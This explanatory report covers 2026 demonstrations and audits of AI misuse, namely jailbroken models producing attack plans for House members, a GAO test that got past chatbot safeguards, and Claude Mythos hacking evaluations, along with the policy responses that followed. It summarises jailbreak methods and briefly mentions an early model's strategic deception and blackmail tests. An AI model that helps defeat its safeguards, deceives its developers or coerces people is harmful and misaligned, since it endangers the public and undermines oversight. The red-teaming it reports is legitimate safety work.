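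In late June 2026, Raw Story's *GOP rep terrified after ‘closed-door demo’ of new tech* (2026) reported that a demonstration had frightened Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chair of the House Homeland Security Committee. It said that Anthropic had shown its Mythos model emptying bank accounts, and had then demonstrated "far more nefarious uses", including a plan to kidnap a lawmaker. The article was based on Garbarino's remarks to Punchbowl News, which attributed the kidnapping plan only to "one unspecified model".

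Garbarino's committee had seen two demonstrations three weeks apart, and the article seems to have merged them. The kidnapping plan almost certainly came from the first, on 22 April. A Politico report reprinted in the House Homeland Security Committee's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026) describes a closed session, open to all House members, with researchers from NCITE, a Department of Homeland Security centre that studies how terrorists use new technology. Garbarino told reporters afterwards that he had asked one model how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds.

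NCITE used American and foreign "jailbroken" models, which no longer had their safeguards, and hid the models' names. The centre had also asked two models for a plan to attack a public celebration. The one with safeguards refused, while the other, whose ability to refuse had been switched off, gave step-by-step instructions.

That comparison shows clearly what safeguards do, but not how useful the instructions were. A plan that appears in three seconds may contain little that someone without expertise couldn't guess, and members had no obvious way to check. Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, said the models answered a question about making a nuclear bomb, but an answer to that question is far from a working design.

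Anthropic gave the second demonstration on 13 May. According to CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic’s Mythos*, Logan Graham of the company's frontier red team, which looks for dangerous abilities in its models, led the session with a colleague from its national security policy team. They showed Mythos working live. Garbarino recalled in the House Homeland Security Committee's *We Need to Be Able to Defend At Computer Speed* (2026) that they told the model to find a weakness in a bank and empty its accounts, which it did, and that it could then repair the weakness. The bank was presumably simulated.

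By late June the kidnapping plan was being attributed to the other demonstration, and the time it reportedly took had grown from under three seconds to 30. Such errors are a common risk with closed showings, because other people have to rely on what the viewers remember, and each retelling can confuse which system did what.

Several of the people best placed to act on the May demonstration could not attend, including Bennie Thompson, the committee's top Democrat, and Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez, the top Republican and Democrat on its cybersecurity subcommittee. Staff were due to summarize it for Ramirez, but by Sutskever's reasoning a summary is a poor substitute for seeing the demonstration.

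#### What the members did next

Members who attended spent much of the time on worries they already had. Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026) reports that they asked how to keep the American lead in computing power and stop China from getting advanced chips. They also discussed safeguards, and what such tools would mean for water systems and local governments with small budgets. A committee aide said the session had reinforced how urgent it was to get the best American models to federal cyber defenders.

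Ogles said that day that he planned a hearing related to Mythos. On 4 June, his subcommittee held a hearing on AI security, where the witnesses included representatives of Google and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body (Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). Committee Democrats asked Anthropic for a classified briefing. Garbarino called for testing and guardrails and welcomed the White House's June executive order, but said, "I don't think we should slow down".

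The committee was already interested in AI before the demonstrations. Graham testified at one of its hearings in December 2025, months before anyone outside Anthropic had heard of Mythos. Nextgov's *Lawmaker calls for GAO review of threat actors weaponizing AI* (2026) reports that on 17 March, five weeks before NCITE's session, August Pfluger, a Texas Republican on the committee, asked for a federal review of the malicious use of AI. In late April, Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed the committee's staff.

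The May showing had a more visible effect on Garbarino's arguments. In June he cited it as the reason agencies needed Mythos, and said that anyone who watched such a demonstration would understand the need to act soon. He thought Anthropic had given the demonstration because Congress usually reacts too late. But he estimated that 95% of his colleagues did not understand what was going on, so whatever attendees learned at the sessions had not spread far.

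Anthropic had a business interest in that conclusion too. The Defense Department had labelled the company a supply chain risk after it resisted some military uses of its models, and committee members asked whether the dispute was keeping Mythos out of other agencies. A demonstration that persuades legislators the government needs a product is good marketing, even if the danger is real and the presenters are sincere. The committee focused mostly on getting the model to defenders, which suited Anthropic and was also an appropriate response to the danger it had shown.

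### The audit of four public chatbots

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, went further than NCITE in checking whether a chatbot's plans would work. Its investigators secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026 and published the results on 18 November. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that the investigators randomly assigned each chatbot to one of two scenarios, a bombing in a city or an attack on the electricity grid, and used well-known techniques to get round the safeguards. Each chatbot produced a plan in less than 12 hours.

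The investigators then visited sites, did research and consulted the commander of a bomb squad, and they judged the plans viable despite some mistakes. Mascaro (2026), in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, reports that one plan put roads in the wrong place and another left out high walls that would have hidden the target. This partly answers the objection that tests are contrived, because the investigators used products that anyone can open and specialists judged the output.

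However, GAO tested each of the four chatbots only once and did not reveal which one produced which plan, so readers can't compare the companies. Even if each attempt had only a 47% chance of success, all four would succeed about one time in 20 (0.47 × 0.47 × 0.47 × 0.47), so the result doesn't show that the method nearly always works. A low success rate would matter less to an attacker who can keep trying. For policy, it would be more useful to know how much the chatbots added to what the same investigators could have found with a search engine, which a count of successes doesn't measure.

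The companies mostly replied that their safeguards had improved since the tests. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can get harmful material by lying about the purpose of a request, but said it could not verify the findings. GAO had withheld details to avoid helping attackers, and gave the companies its findings on request. The audit ran until October, so the tests were about seven months old by the time legislators read about them.

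Maggie Hassan, a Democratic senator from New Hampshire, responded the same day, saying the threat was "no longer theoretical". She will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January 2027, and promised that one of her first hearings would cover the risks of AI and ways to make it safer.

The report probably affected the timing and content of that promise more than it changed Hassan's views. She had asked GAO for the investigation, which began in December 2025, so she was worried well before she had the results. Her power to act changed in November. A senator in the minority can request an audit, but a committee chair decides which hearings take place. She also had other reasons for concern by then. The authorities said gunmen in Florida and Canada had used AI to plan shootings, and in September Anthropic disclosed that users in Yemen had tried and failed to use its model to build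 missiles.

Asking for the evidence in advance was still sensible. An official who already wanted to act got specific evidence to show colleagues, and it came from an auditor with nothing to sell. But a hearing is only a small step, and as of early December Hassan had not yet held it.

### Did it matter whether the public had the system?

Only Anthropic's May showing to the House committee was strictly a pre-release demonstration among these tests. GAO tested public products, and NCITE's models were mostly easy to get, as Ogles remarked after the April session. Urbina and colleagues used their own company's program, but similar software was freely available. Anthropic ran its first blackmail tests on Claude Opus 4 before releasing it but published the result on the day of release, which gave outsiders no time to respond. The only earlier outside warning came privately from Apollo Research,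 a safety group that tested an early version and advised Anthropic not to deploy it because it engaged in strategic deception.

The difference mattered a great deal for hacking, because legislators who saw Mythos in May could still help defenders use their head start. Defenders had no comparable head start after NCITE's session. Terrorists could already download models without safeguards, and persuading a company to delay its next release would not remove those models.

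A public system may be more persuasive to a sceptic. Millions of people used the chatbots GAO tested, so nobody could tell Hassan they were laboratory curiosities. Outsiders could also rerun Anthropic's blackmail scenario on models they had access to, which is how a critic discovered that one instruction made so much difference. House members couldn't run their own tests on Mythos. They saw it succeed at a task its developer had chosen, in a demonstration the developer's staff ran, and had to trust that the task was fair.

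## Claude Mythos Preview: what was shown in April 2026 and how far it was true

By the time House members watched Mythos Preview in May, outsiders had better evidence of what it could do. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested the model, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had used it on its own code.

The public first learned of the model in March, when human error and a misconfigured publishing system exposed an Anthropic blog post that called it "a step change", according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. Anthropic announced the model two weeks later, on 7 April. It had evidently planned to publish something, since it had already written the post, but after the leak it could no longer keep the model secret.

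### What Anthropic announced and what it wanted

Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. An attacker has to find a mistake in a program and then build an exploit, which uses the mistake to crash the program or take control of it.

Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another was in video software, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. The people who maintain each program had already repaired both flaws.

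Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to 11 named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations. They were to use it to repair their own software and open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. It also promised to report within 90 days on what it had learned.

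In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic's Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) urged companies to install security updates faster, search for flaws with models already on sale and prepare for more attacks. They hoped Glasswing would start a conversation "in earnest" about rebuilding computer security. Anthropic also invited other AI developers to help set standards, and suggested that an independent body might eventually run projects like Glasswing.

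Anthropic's public requests to governments were much vaguer. It said they should help assess and reduce the national security risks of AI models, and help the United States and its allies keep "a decisive lead in AI technology". It proposed no law and no limit on AI development, and it asked nothing of the general public.

Anthropic therefore explicitly aimed to prompt a response from the software industry. From what it published, a government response looks more like a welcome side effect, but Anthropic may have made more specific requests in its private discussions with officials.

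### Anthropic's own tests

Carlini and colleagues put the model on an isolated computer with a program and its source code, and gave it a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a security flaw. They ran many copies at once and gave each a different file, starting with the files the model had rated most likely to contain flaws. Another copy then checked whether each report was real and important. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

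They also compared the model with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model, at building exploits for known flaws in Firefox. Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. These exploits would not have been enough to take over an ordinary user's computer, because the test left out the browser's sandbox, which separates a compromised web page from the rest of the machine.

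Another test, covering about a thousand open-source projects, used a scale of 1 to 5 to grade the worst crash each model could cause. Opus 4.6's highest grade was 3, which it reached once. Mythos Preview reached grade 5, full control of the program, on ten fully updated targets.

Anthropic had not specifically trained the model to hack. Carlini and colleagues attributed its hacking skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. If they were right, other developers would produce models with similar hacking skill just by trying to make them better at programming.

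The claim about thousands of serious flaws relied heavily on the model's own ratings. Security contractors had checked 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. More than 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired, so Anthropic withheld the details, and Carlini and colleagues admitted that this made some of their claims hard to verify. They promised to publish the documents corresponding to their cryptographic hashes within 135 days of reporting each flaw.

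### The British tests

The AI Security Institute gave the model hacking puzzles and a simulated attack on a company's network. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. The simulated attack had 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and the institute estimated that it would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

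The institute had told the model to attack and given it access to the network. Nobody was defending the network, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would normally set off an alarm. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had gained access to them. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

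In May the AI Security Institute tested a newer version of the model. The results below come from its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and its April report.

| Model | Finished the 32-step attack | Finished a second simulated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 | Never |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Never |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

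Ten attempts per model are too few for a precise comparison. If two equally skilled models made ten attempts each and succeeded nine times in total, one would lead the other by three or more successes about 37% of the time. The second attack is better evidence that the newer version was stronger, because no other model had finished it.

The institute also estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long they would take an expert. In February it calculated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat that trend, but the institute could not tell whether a faster trend had begun. Mythos Preview solved the institute's six longest tasks on every attempt, so the test was too easy to measure the model's limits.

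### What Mozilla found in Firefox

Mozilla could judge better than the institute whether the model worked on real software. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) reported that an early version of Mythos Preview had found 271 flaws, which Mozilla repaired in Firefox 150. Opus 4.6 had led to only 22 repairs in Firefox 148.

Much of this twelvefold increase may have come from better methods. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, its engineers had meanwhile built a system that let a model check suspected bugs by running code, and that sorted the results and removed duplicates. They credited both the system and the better models. A fair comparison would run both models through the same system, on the same code and with the same budget.

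Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Mythos Preview found roughly 308 of them, including those fixed in other versions of Firefox. The remaining 115 or so came from outside reports, other AI models and older techniques. That was still about four times the usual monthly total, so the number of flaws found had risen sharply even without Mythos.

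Of the 271 flaws in the announcement, Mozilla rated 180 high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. A high rating means ordinary use, such as visiting a web page, could trigger the flaw. An attacker would usually have to combine several such flaws to take over Firefox, and Mozilla doesn't generally build exploits to see whether that would work.

Mozilla considered the model as capable as the world's best security researchers, but had not seen it find any flaw that an elite researcher could not have found. This suggests that Mythos Preview made expert work much cheaper without introducing new kinds of attack. That is reassuring for defenders with enough staff, though more than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort.

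### Thousands of flaws, few repairs

On 22 May, Anthropic reported that it and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Most details of the partners' findings were still secret, but Anthropic gave fuller figures for its own search of more than 1,000 open-source projects.

| Flaws that the model rated high or critical | Number |
|---|---|
| The model reported | 6,202 |
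| Security researchers checked | 1,752 |
| They judged real | 1,587 |
| They judged real and high or critical | 1,094 |
| Anthropic told maintainers about | 530 |
| Maintainers repaired | 75 |

About 91% of the flaws that researchers checked were real, which is impressive when many maintainers were struggling with large numbers of worthless AI-written reports. The severity ratings were less reliable. Researchers confirmed only 62% of the checked flaws as high or critical, so the early agreement on 198 reports had made the ratings look more reliable than they were.

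Garrity (2026) gave a harsher assessment in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, which examined Anthropic's public list of disclosed flaws nearly five months after the launch. Among flaws rated by both the model and the maintainers, the model rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers may rate flaws lower to avoid alarming their users, but they also know whether an attacker could reach the faulty code.

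Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws. He also doubted Anthropic's claim that more than nine in ten findings were real, because the list contained more withdrawn and duplicate entries than repaired ones. That comparison is weak because most entries were still waiting for a maintainer to act, and the withdrawn ones made up only 9% of the list.

The slow pace of repairs is harder to dispute. By then Anthropic had 26,153 findings. Its list showed 202 repairs and its dashboard showed 421, figures Garrity could not reconcile, but either is less than 2% of the total. Anthropic had explained in May that people had to check each report, that some repairs happened without public notice, and that volunteer maintainers were overloaded. Some maintainers had asked it to report flaws more slowly.

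Companies repaired their own code much faster because they didn't have to contact a stranger and wait for a volunteer to find time. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers repaired more than 2,100 flaws using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy.

### How big the leap was

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June. It combined about 15 sets of hacking tests, most of which measure skill at building exploits, into a single index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, so on that trend such a model would have arrived around November. The 90% confidence interval ran from 3 to 13 months, so the size of the jump is uncertain, but Epoch AI had little doubt that it was real.

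Epoch AI was much less sure about the model's ability to find flaws. In April, 21 large organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws than the 2025 level, and in May they recorded 262% more. But Glasswing had also caused a surge in spending on the search for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones with the same money. AISLE, a start-up, claimed that small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program, so this claim is only partial evidence that other models could have found them.

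Curl, a program that transfers data between computers, was a difficult test because people had already examined it heavily with other AI tools. Mythos Preview reported five flaws, but only one proved to be a real security problem, and it was minor. Curl's lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that the model did better than earlier tools. Epoch AI thought the model's main practical advantages in finding flaws were fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity. Garrity's later figures cast doubt on its judgement of severity.

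Most of Anthropic's best-known numbers counted the flaws the model found, but its improvement at finding flaws was less certain than its improvement at exploiting them. The company was more worried about exploits. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote that the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks concerned them most and was one of the main reasons for limiting access. Anthropic could have avoided some of the later argument if it had made the distinction between finding and exploiting flaws more prominent in April.

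### The marketing objection

Many critics thought the announcement was an advertisement. A company that calls its product too dangerous to sell also tells customers how powerful it is, and newspapers repeat the message for free. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security specialist who takes hacking seriously, called the project "a fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) and complained that the press had repeated Anthropic's claims uncritically.

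Marcus, who had compared the episode to GPT-2, pointed out that Anthropic's valuation rose sharply after the announcement, and he summed up the strategy as "Scare, hype, release." The timing of the release encouraged this suspicion, because it came just over a week after the company confidentially filed to go public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*).

Anthropic also assessed the danger of its own product, choosing most of the early tests and using its own model to rate the severity of most of the flaws. It then offered to sell the model as a remedy, charging Glasswing members $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) read and $125 per million written once their free credits ran out. Everyone else had a new reason to buy Anthropic's weaker models, though the company also recommended its competitors' models.

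Outsiders could check very little of this at first. Anthropic kept nearly all the flaws secret, and the partners who could test the model got it for free. Even in June, Schneier thought there was "something fishy" about the repair figures and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it.

Some critics also doubted the model's ability. The day after the announcement, Marcus's *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* objected that the Firefox test had switched off sandboxing, that freely available models could do a fair amount of the same work in simplified conditions, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than recent models. But Marcus accepted that it showed a need for better regulation and technical preparation, and disagreed with Anthropic mainly about how urgent the danger was.

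In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport saw no evidence yet that the model had significantly changed the situation. Based on some early outside tests, he thought it might be Opus 4.6 tuned to do well on a few benchmarks. He also noted that Anthropic had accidentally leaked the code of its own programming tool a week earlier, and that researchers had quickly found serious flaws in it.

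### How well the objection holds up

Newport's suspicion was reasonable in April, but later tests contradicted it. The AI Security Institute watched Mythos Preview finish attacks that no earlier model had finished. Mozilla was less independent because it was working with Anthropic, but it published a sample of its bug reports, which specialists could examine. Marcus was right about the sandbox, but his point doesn't apply to Linux, where the model combined several flaws to give an ordinary user full control of the machine.

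Schneier flatly denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. The public evidence was too limited to support either such a firm denial or the headlines he disliked.

The suspicion about motives is much harder to settle, because a cautious company and one looking for publicity would both have withheld the model in April. The company gave up sales by withholding it, but a later stock offering could more than make up for them. Outsiders can still check the company's claims, and the main claim about exploits has held up well.

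It may never be clear how much harm the preview prevented. If defenders fix a flaw before anyone uses it, no attack happens, and the warning looks exaggerated. After programmers spent years fixing the year 2000 computer bug, people argued about whether the warnings had been exaggerated.

On 30 April, just over three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, the AI Security Institute published results showing that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Mythos at the 32-step attack. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) gave GPT-5.5's score as 2 out of 10, while the institute's figure in May was 3, and added that it beat Mythos on a range of hacking puzzles. OpenAI, as a competitor, had no reason to help Anthropic's publicity, so GPT-5.5's success supports the claim that dangerous hacking skills were arriving. It also undermines the idea that Mythos was far more capable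 than any other model.

Epoch AI later explained part of the confusion. Testers had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview, while Glasswing members had a stronger one. Many of the tests were also so easy for both models that the difference didn't show. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend, and the stronger version of Mythos was seven months ahead.

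OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to the public with strict safeguards and gave a less restricted version only to approved defenders, and no catastrophe followed. Anthropic might have been able to do the same in April, but in May it still said no company had strong enough safeguards for a model like Mythos.

### How much time the preview bought

Axios reported that Anthropic had expected competitors to need 6 to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking skills. They matched the early version of Mythos in about three weeks. The stronger version probably had a longer lead. If OpenAI stayed three months ahead of Epoch AI's trend, it would have matched that version in late August, about four months after GPT-5.5. This is a rough estimate, but it is still earlier than Anthropic's shortest prediction.

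For defenders, the more important date is when attackers can use such a model. Attackers might bypass the safeguards on a public model, steal a restricted one or download one without safeguards. Any of these could happen well after a competitor catches up, so GPT-5.5 shortened defenders' head start but did not end it.

A few months were enough for Mozilla, which repaired hundreds of flaws in one release, but far too short for many volunteer projects. Another six months would not help maintainers who already have more reports than they can read, unless someone also provides people to handle those reports. Anthropic had committed up to 25 times as much in free use of its model as it donated to open-source security groups. Credits cost a company less than cash, but giving so much more in credits looks unwise now that repairs have turned out to be the bottleneck.

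Repairing a flaw also creates a short-term danger. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could build an exploit from the public notice of a flaw and the code that fixed it, which used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks. Users who don't install the update are therefore in more danger after the repair than before it, so quick updates become much more important when a programme produces thousands of repairs.

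### Claude Fable 5

On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos, to the public. Approved organisations received Claude Mythos 5, which Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes as the same model without some of the safeguards. If a Fable 5 user asks about hacking or certain biological subjects, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 usually answers instead.

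Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Nolan that the company was releasing Fable 5 because it felt more confident in its safeguards. Penn said the safeguards might block some harmless requests at first and that Anthropic was working to improve them. At least 95% of early sessions ran entirely on Fable 5. The model cost twice as much as Opus 4.8 but less than half as much as Mythos Preview.

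Marcus saw the release as proof that the original danger had been exaggerated. But the public still could not use the hacking ability that Anthropic had warned about, unless someone found a way round the safeguards. The company had also said in April that general release was its eventual goal, but that better safeguards had to come first.

The speed of the change is harder to explain. On 22 May, Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models, yet it released Fable 5 only 18 days later. Anthropic said it had tested extensively whether people could get round the new safeguards, so they may have been nearly ready in May. It was also preparing to sell shares, and its closest competitor already had a similar model on the market.

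## How governments responded to Mythos

On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met the heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs at the Treasury. Jamie Dimon could not attend, but his bank, JPMorgan, was already one of Anthropic's partners. According to Bloomberg, Bessent and Powell wanted the banks to know about the risks from Mythos and similar models and to take precautions. Some of Bloomberg's sources thought Powell's presence showed that the worry was about the whole financial system, not the administration's feud with Anthropic.

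Three days later the Bank of Canada discussed the model with Canada's largest lenders. The Bank of England was planning a similar meeting with the heads of banks and insurers.

The American meeting did little to change how the government supervises banks. In a letter of 3 June published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), its top Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, complained that Bessent had "merely convened a meeting" and asked Anthropic for access to Mythos, while regulators kept loosening their rules. She objected to a proposal that would let examiners act on a security weakness only if it was "likely" to do material harm to a bank's finances. Examiners would struggle to show that about flaws nobody has attacked yet, which are the flaws Mythos finds. Regulators had proposed the rule in October 2025, and Warren might well have opposed it without Mythos. Still, the regulators could have reconsidered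 it without a new law.

### Who could have the model

On 17 April Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Trump administration officials to discuss access to Mythos. The White House called the meeting "productive and constructive". The administration wanted wider access for the government, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). This was awkward because the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and federal agencies were still banned from using its products.

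By the end of April the White House was also opposing Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos, which would have brought the total to roughly 120. It cited security and computing power (The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*). Officials reportedly thought Anthropic lacked the computers to serve so many customers. Anthropic told Axios that "compute is not a constraint" and that it was still discussing new participants with the government (*Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026).

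The security argument has some force, since every extra organisation gives thieves another place to steal access from. But companies outside the programme could not use Mythos to repair their software while the two sides talked. Anthropic announced its larger expansion, to about 150 more organisations, on 2 June, almost five weeks after the dispute became public.

No law gave the White House a say in the matter. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, had already told Fox News on 10 April that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic had described withholding the model as its own decision. Both accounts could be true, but by May the company was clearly negotiating with the government over its customer list.

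### "Just like an FDA drug"

On 5 May CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, and that developers often supplied models with their safeguards reduced or removed. Testers need these versions because they can learn little about a model's abilities if it refuses every dangerous request.

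The next morning Hassett went much further, telling Fox Business that the administration was considering an executive order under which companies could release future models only after they had been proved safe, "just like an FDA drug". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows a new medicine onto the American market only after its maker has shown that it works and is safe enough. In *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*, Goldman (2026) described the idea as a reversal for an administration that had scrapped President Biden's rules on AI testing. The idea would also have cost far more than CAISI could afford, as Congress had set aside at most $10 million to expand the centre.

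Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, said in a written statement that evening that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers" (Bloomberg, *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won’t Pick Winners in AI Race*, 2026). Wiles also played down Hassett's remarks inside the government, according to Görgen's *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (2026). The retreat therefore came from Hassett's colleagues, and he doesn't seem to have taken the comparison back himself.

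David Sacks, an investor who was the White House's AI adviser until March, disagreed with the whole approach. He said Chinese and other models would have advanced hacking skills within six months, so the government should strengthen American computer systems rather than restrict American companies. This is a good argument for strengthening those systems but a weaker one against testing models, because officials who know what the newest models can do know better what to strengthen.

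### The order that Trump cancelled and then signed

The White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch President Trump sign an executive order on the afternoon of 21 May. It called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already in the air.

*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that Sacks had telephoned the president that morning, "unbeknownst to anybody", according to one official. Sacks was worried that voluntary reviews would turn into a licensing system and slow American developers. Trump told reporters that he didn't want to endanger the country's lead over China. A source gave Axios a simpler explanation, saying that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted" (*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, 2026). "Doomer"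 is a derogatory term for someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI also helped stop the order, according to Semafor, while OpenAI supported it. Musk said he spoke to Trump only after the president had decided. If so, Sacks's call better explains the cancellation, though Musk may have helped keep the order on hold.

Trump signed a very similar order on 2 June, 12 days later. It isn't clear what changed his mind. Bessent, Wiles and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had treated Mythos as a national security emergency, and they still wanted an order. Trump was also under pressure from his own supporters. Days before the cancelled ceremony, Steve Bannon and more than 60 allied figures had urged him to make testing compulsory. The opponents' main gain was a cut in the government review period from 90 days in the leaked draft to 30.

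### What the order does

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is mostly about defending computers. It gives agencies 30 days to start strengthening federal systems and tells them to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools. It also creates a Treasury-led clearinghouse where companies and officials can share information about software flaws, avoid duplicate searches and decide which flaws to repair first. This may be the most useful part of the order, because maintainers had repaired few of the flaws Mythos found.

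The part that caused the argument covers new models, and participation is voluntary. It works as follows:

- Agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack.
- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and the defence of secret networks, decides how high a model must score to count as a "covered frontier model".
- A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies.
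- If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.
- The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Under the order, the 30 days end when trusted partners get the model, and the public may have to wait longer. News reports often incorrectly described the period as a review before public release. The order sets no deadline for deciding whether a model qualifies, so the whole process could take well over a month.

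Developers cared about the length of the review because a longer one gives officials more time to understand a model but can delay defenders' access to it. Anthropic's staff began using a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, 42 days before its partners received it. A 30-day review could have been finished in that period without delaying anybody. If Anthropic had given officials the model on the first day and they had used a full 90 days, the partners would have waited until 25 May, losing almost seven weeks in which to repair their software.

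The order says that nothing in its section on new models authorises a compulsory system of licences or permits. This prevents anyone from using the section as the legal basis for such a system but does not ban licensing, a distinction that mattered within ten days. A separate clause leaves agencies' existing legal powers alone.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identified other gaps. A developer can decline to take part, the order doesn't define a covered model, and the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse. The test also covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify unless it was also good at hacking.

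### What the June letter restricted

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to approved organisations on 9 June. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The law firm Spencer Fane wrote in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply.

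The letter named both new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but not Mythos Preview, the model from April, and Anthropic said that access to its other models would continue. The letter did not forbid Americans to use the two new models. But Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, and the restriction also covered its own foreign employees, so it switched both models off for everyone. People later described this as a ban on Mythos, a ban on Fable or a worldwide ban, but each description is incomplete.

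The letter did not explain the danger. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says officials told the company only verbally about a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud-computing backer, had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. The administration said Anthropic had not taken Amazon's concerns seriously.

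Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. It reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models found the same flaws, and that all eight models it tried on the exploit could write it, including its own small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but Alex Stamos, an outside specialist and former Facebook security chief who reviewed an analysis of Amazon's work, agreed. He told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" believed there was a factual basis for the government's action (ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026)).

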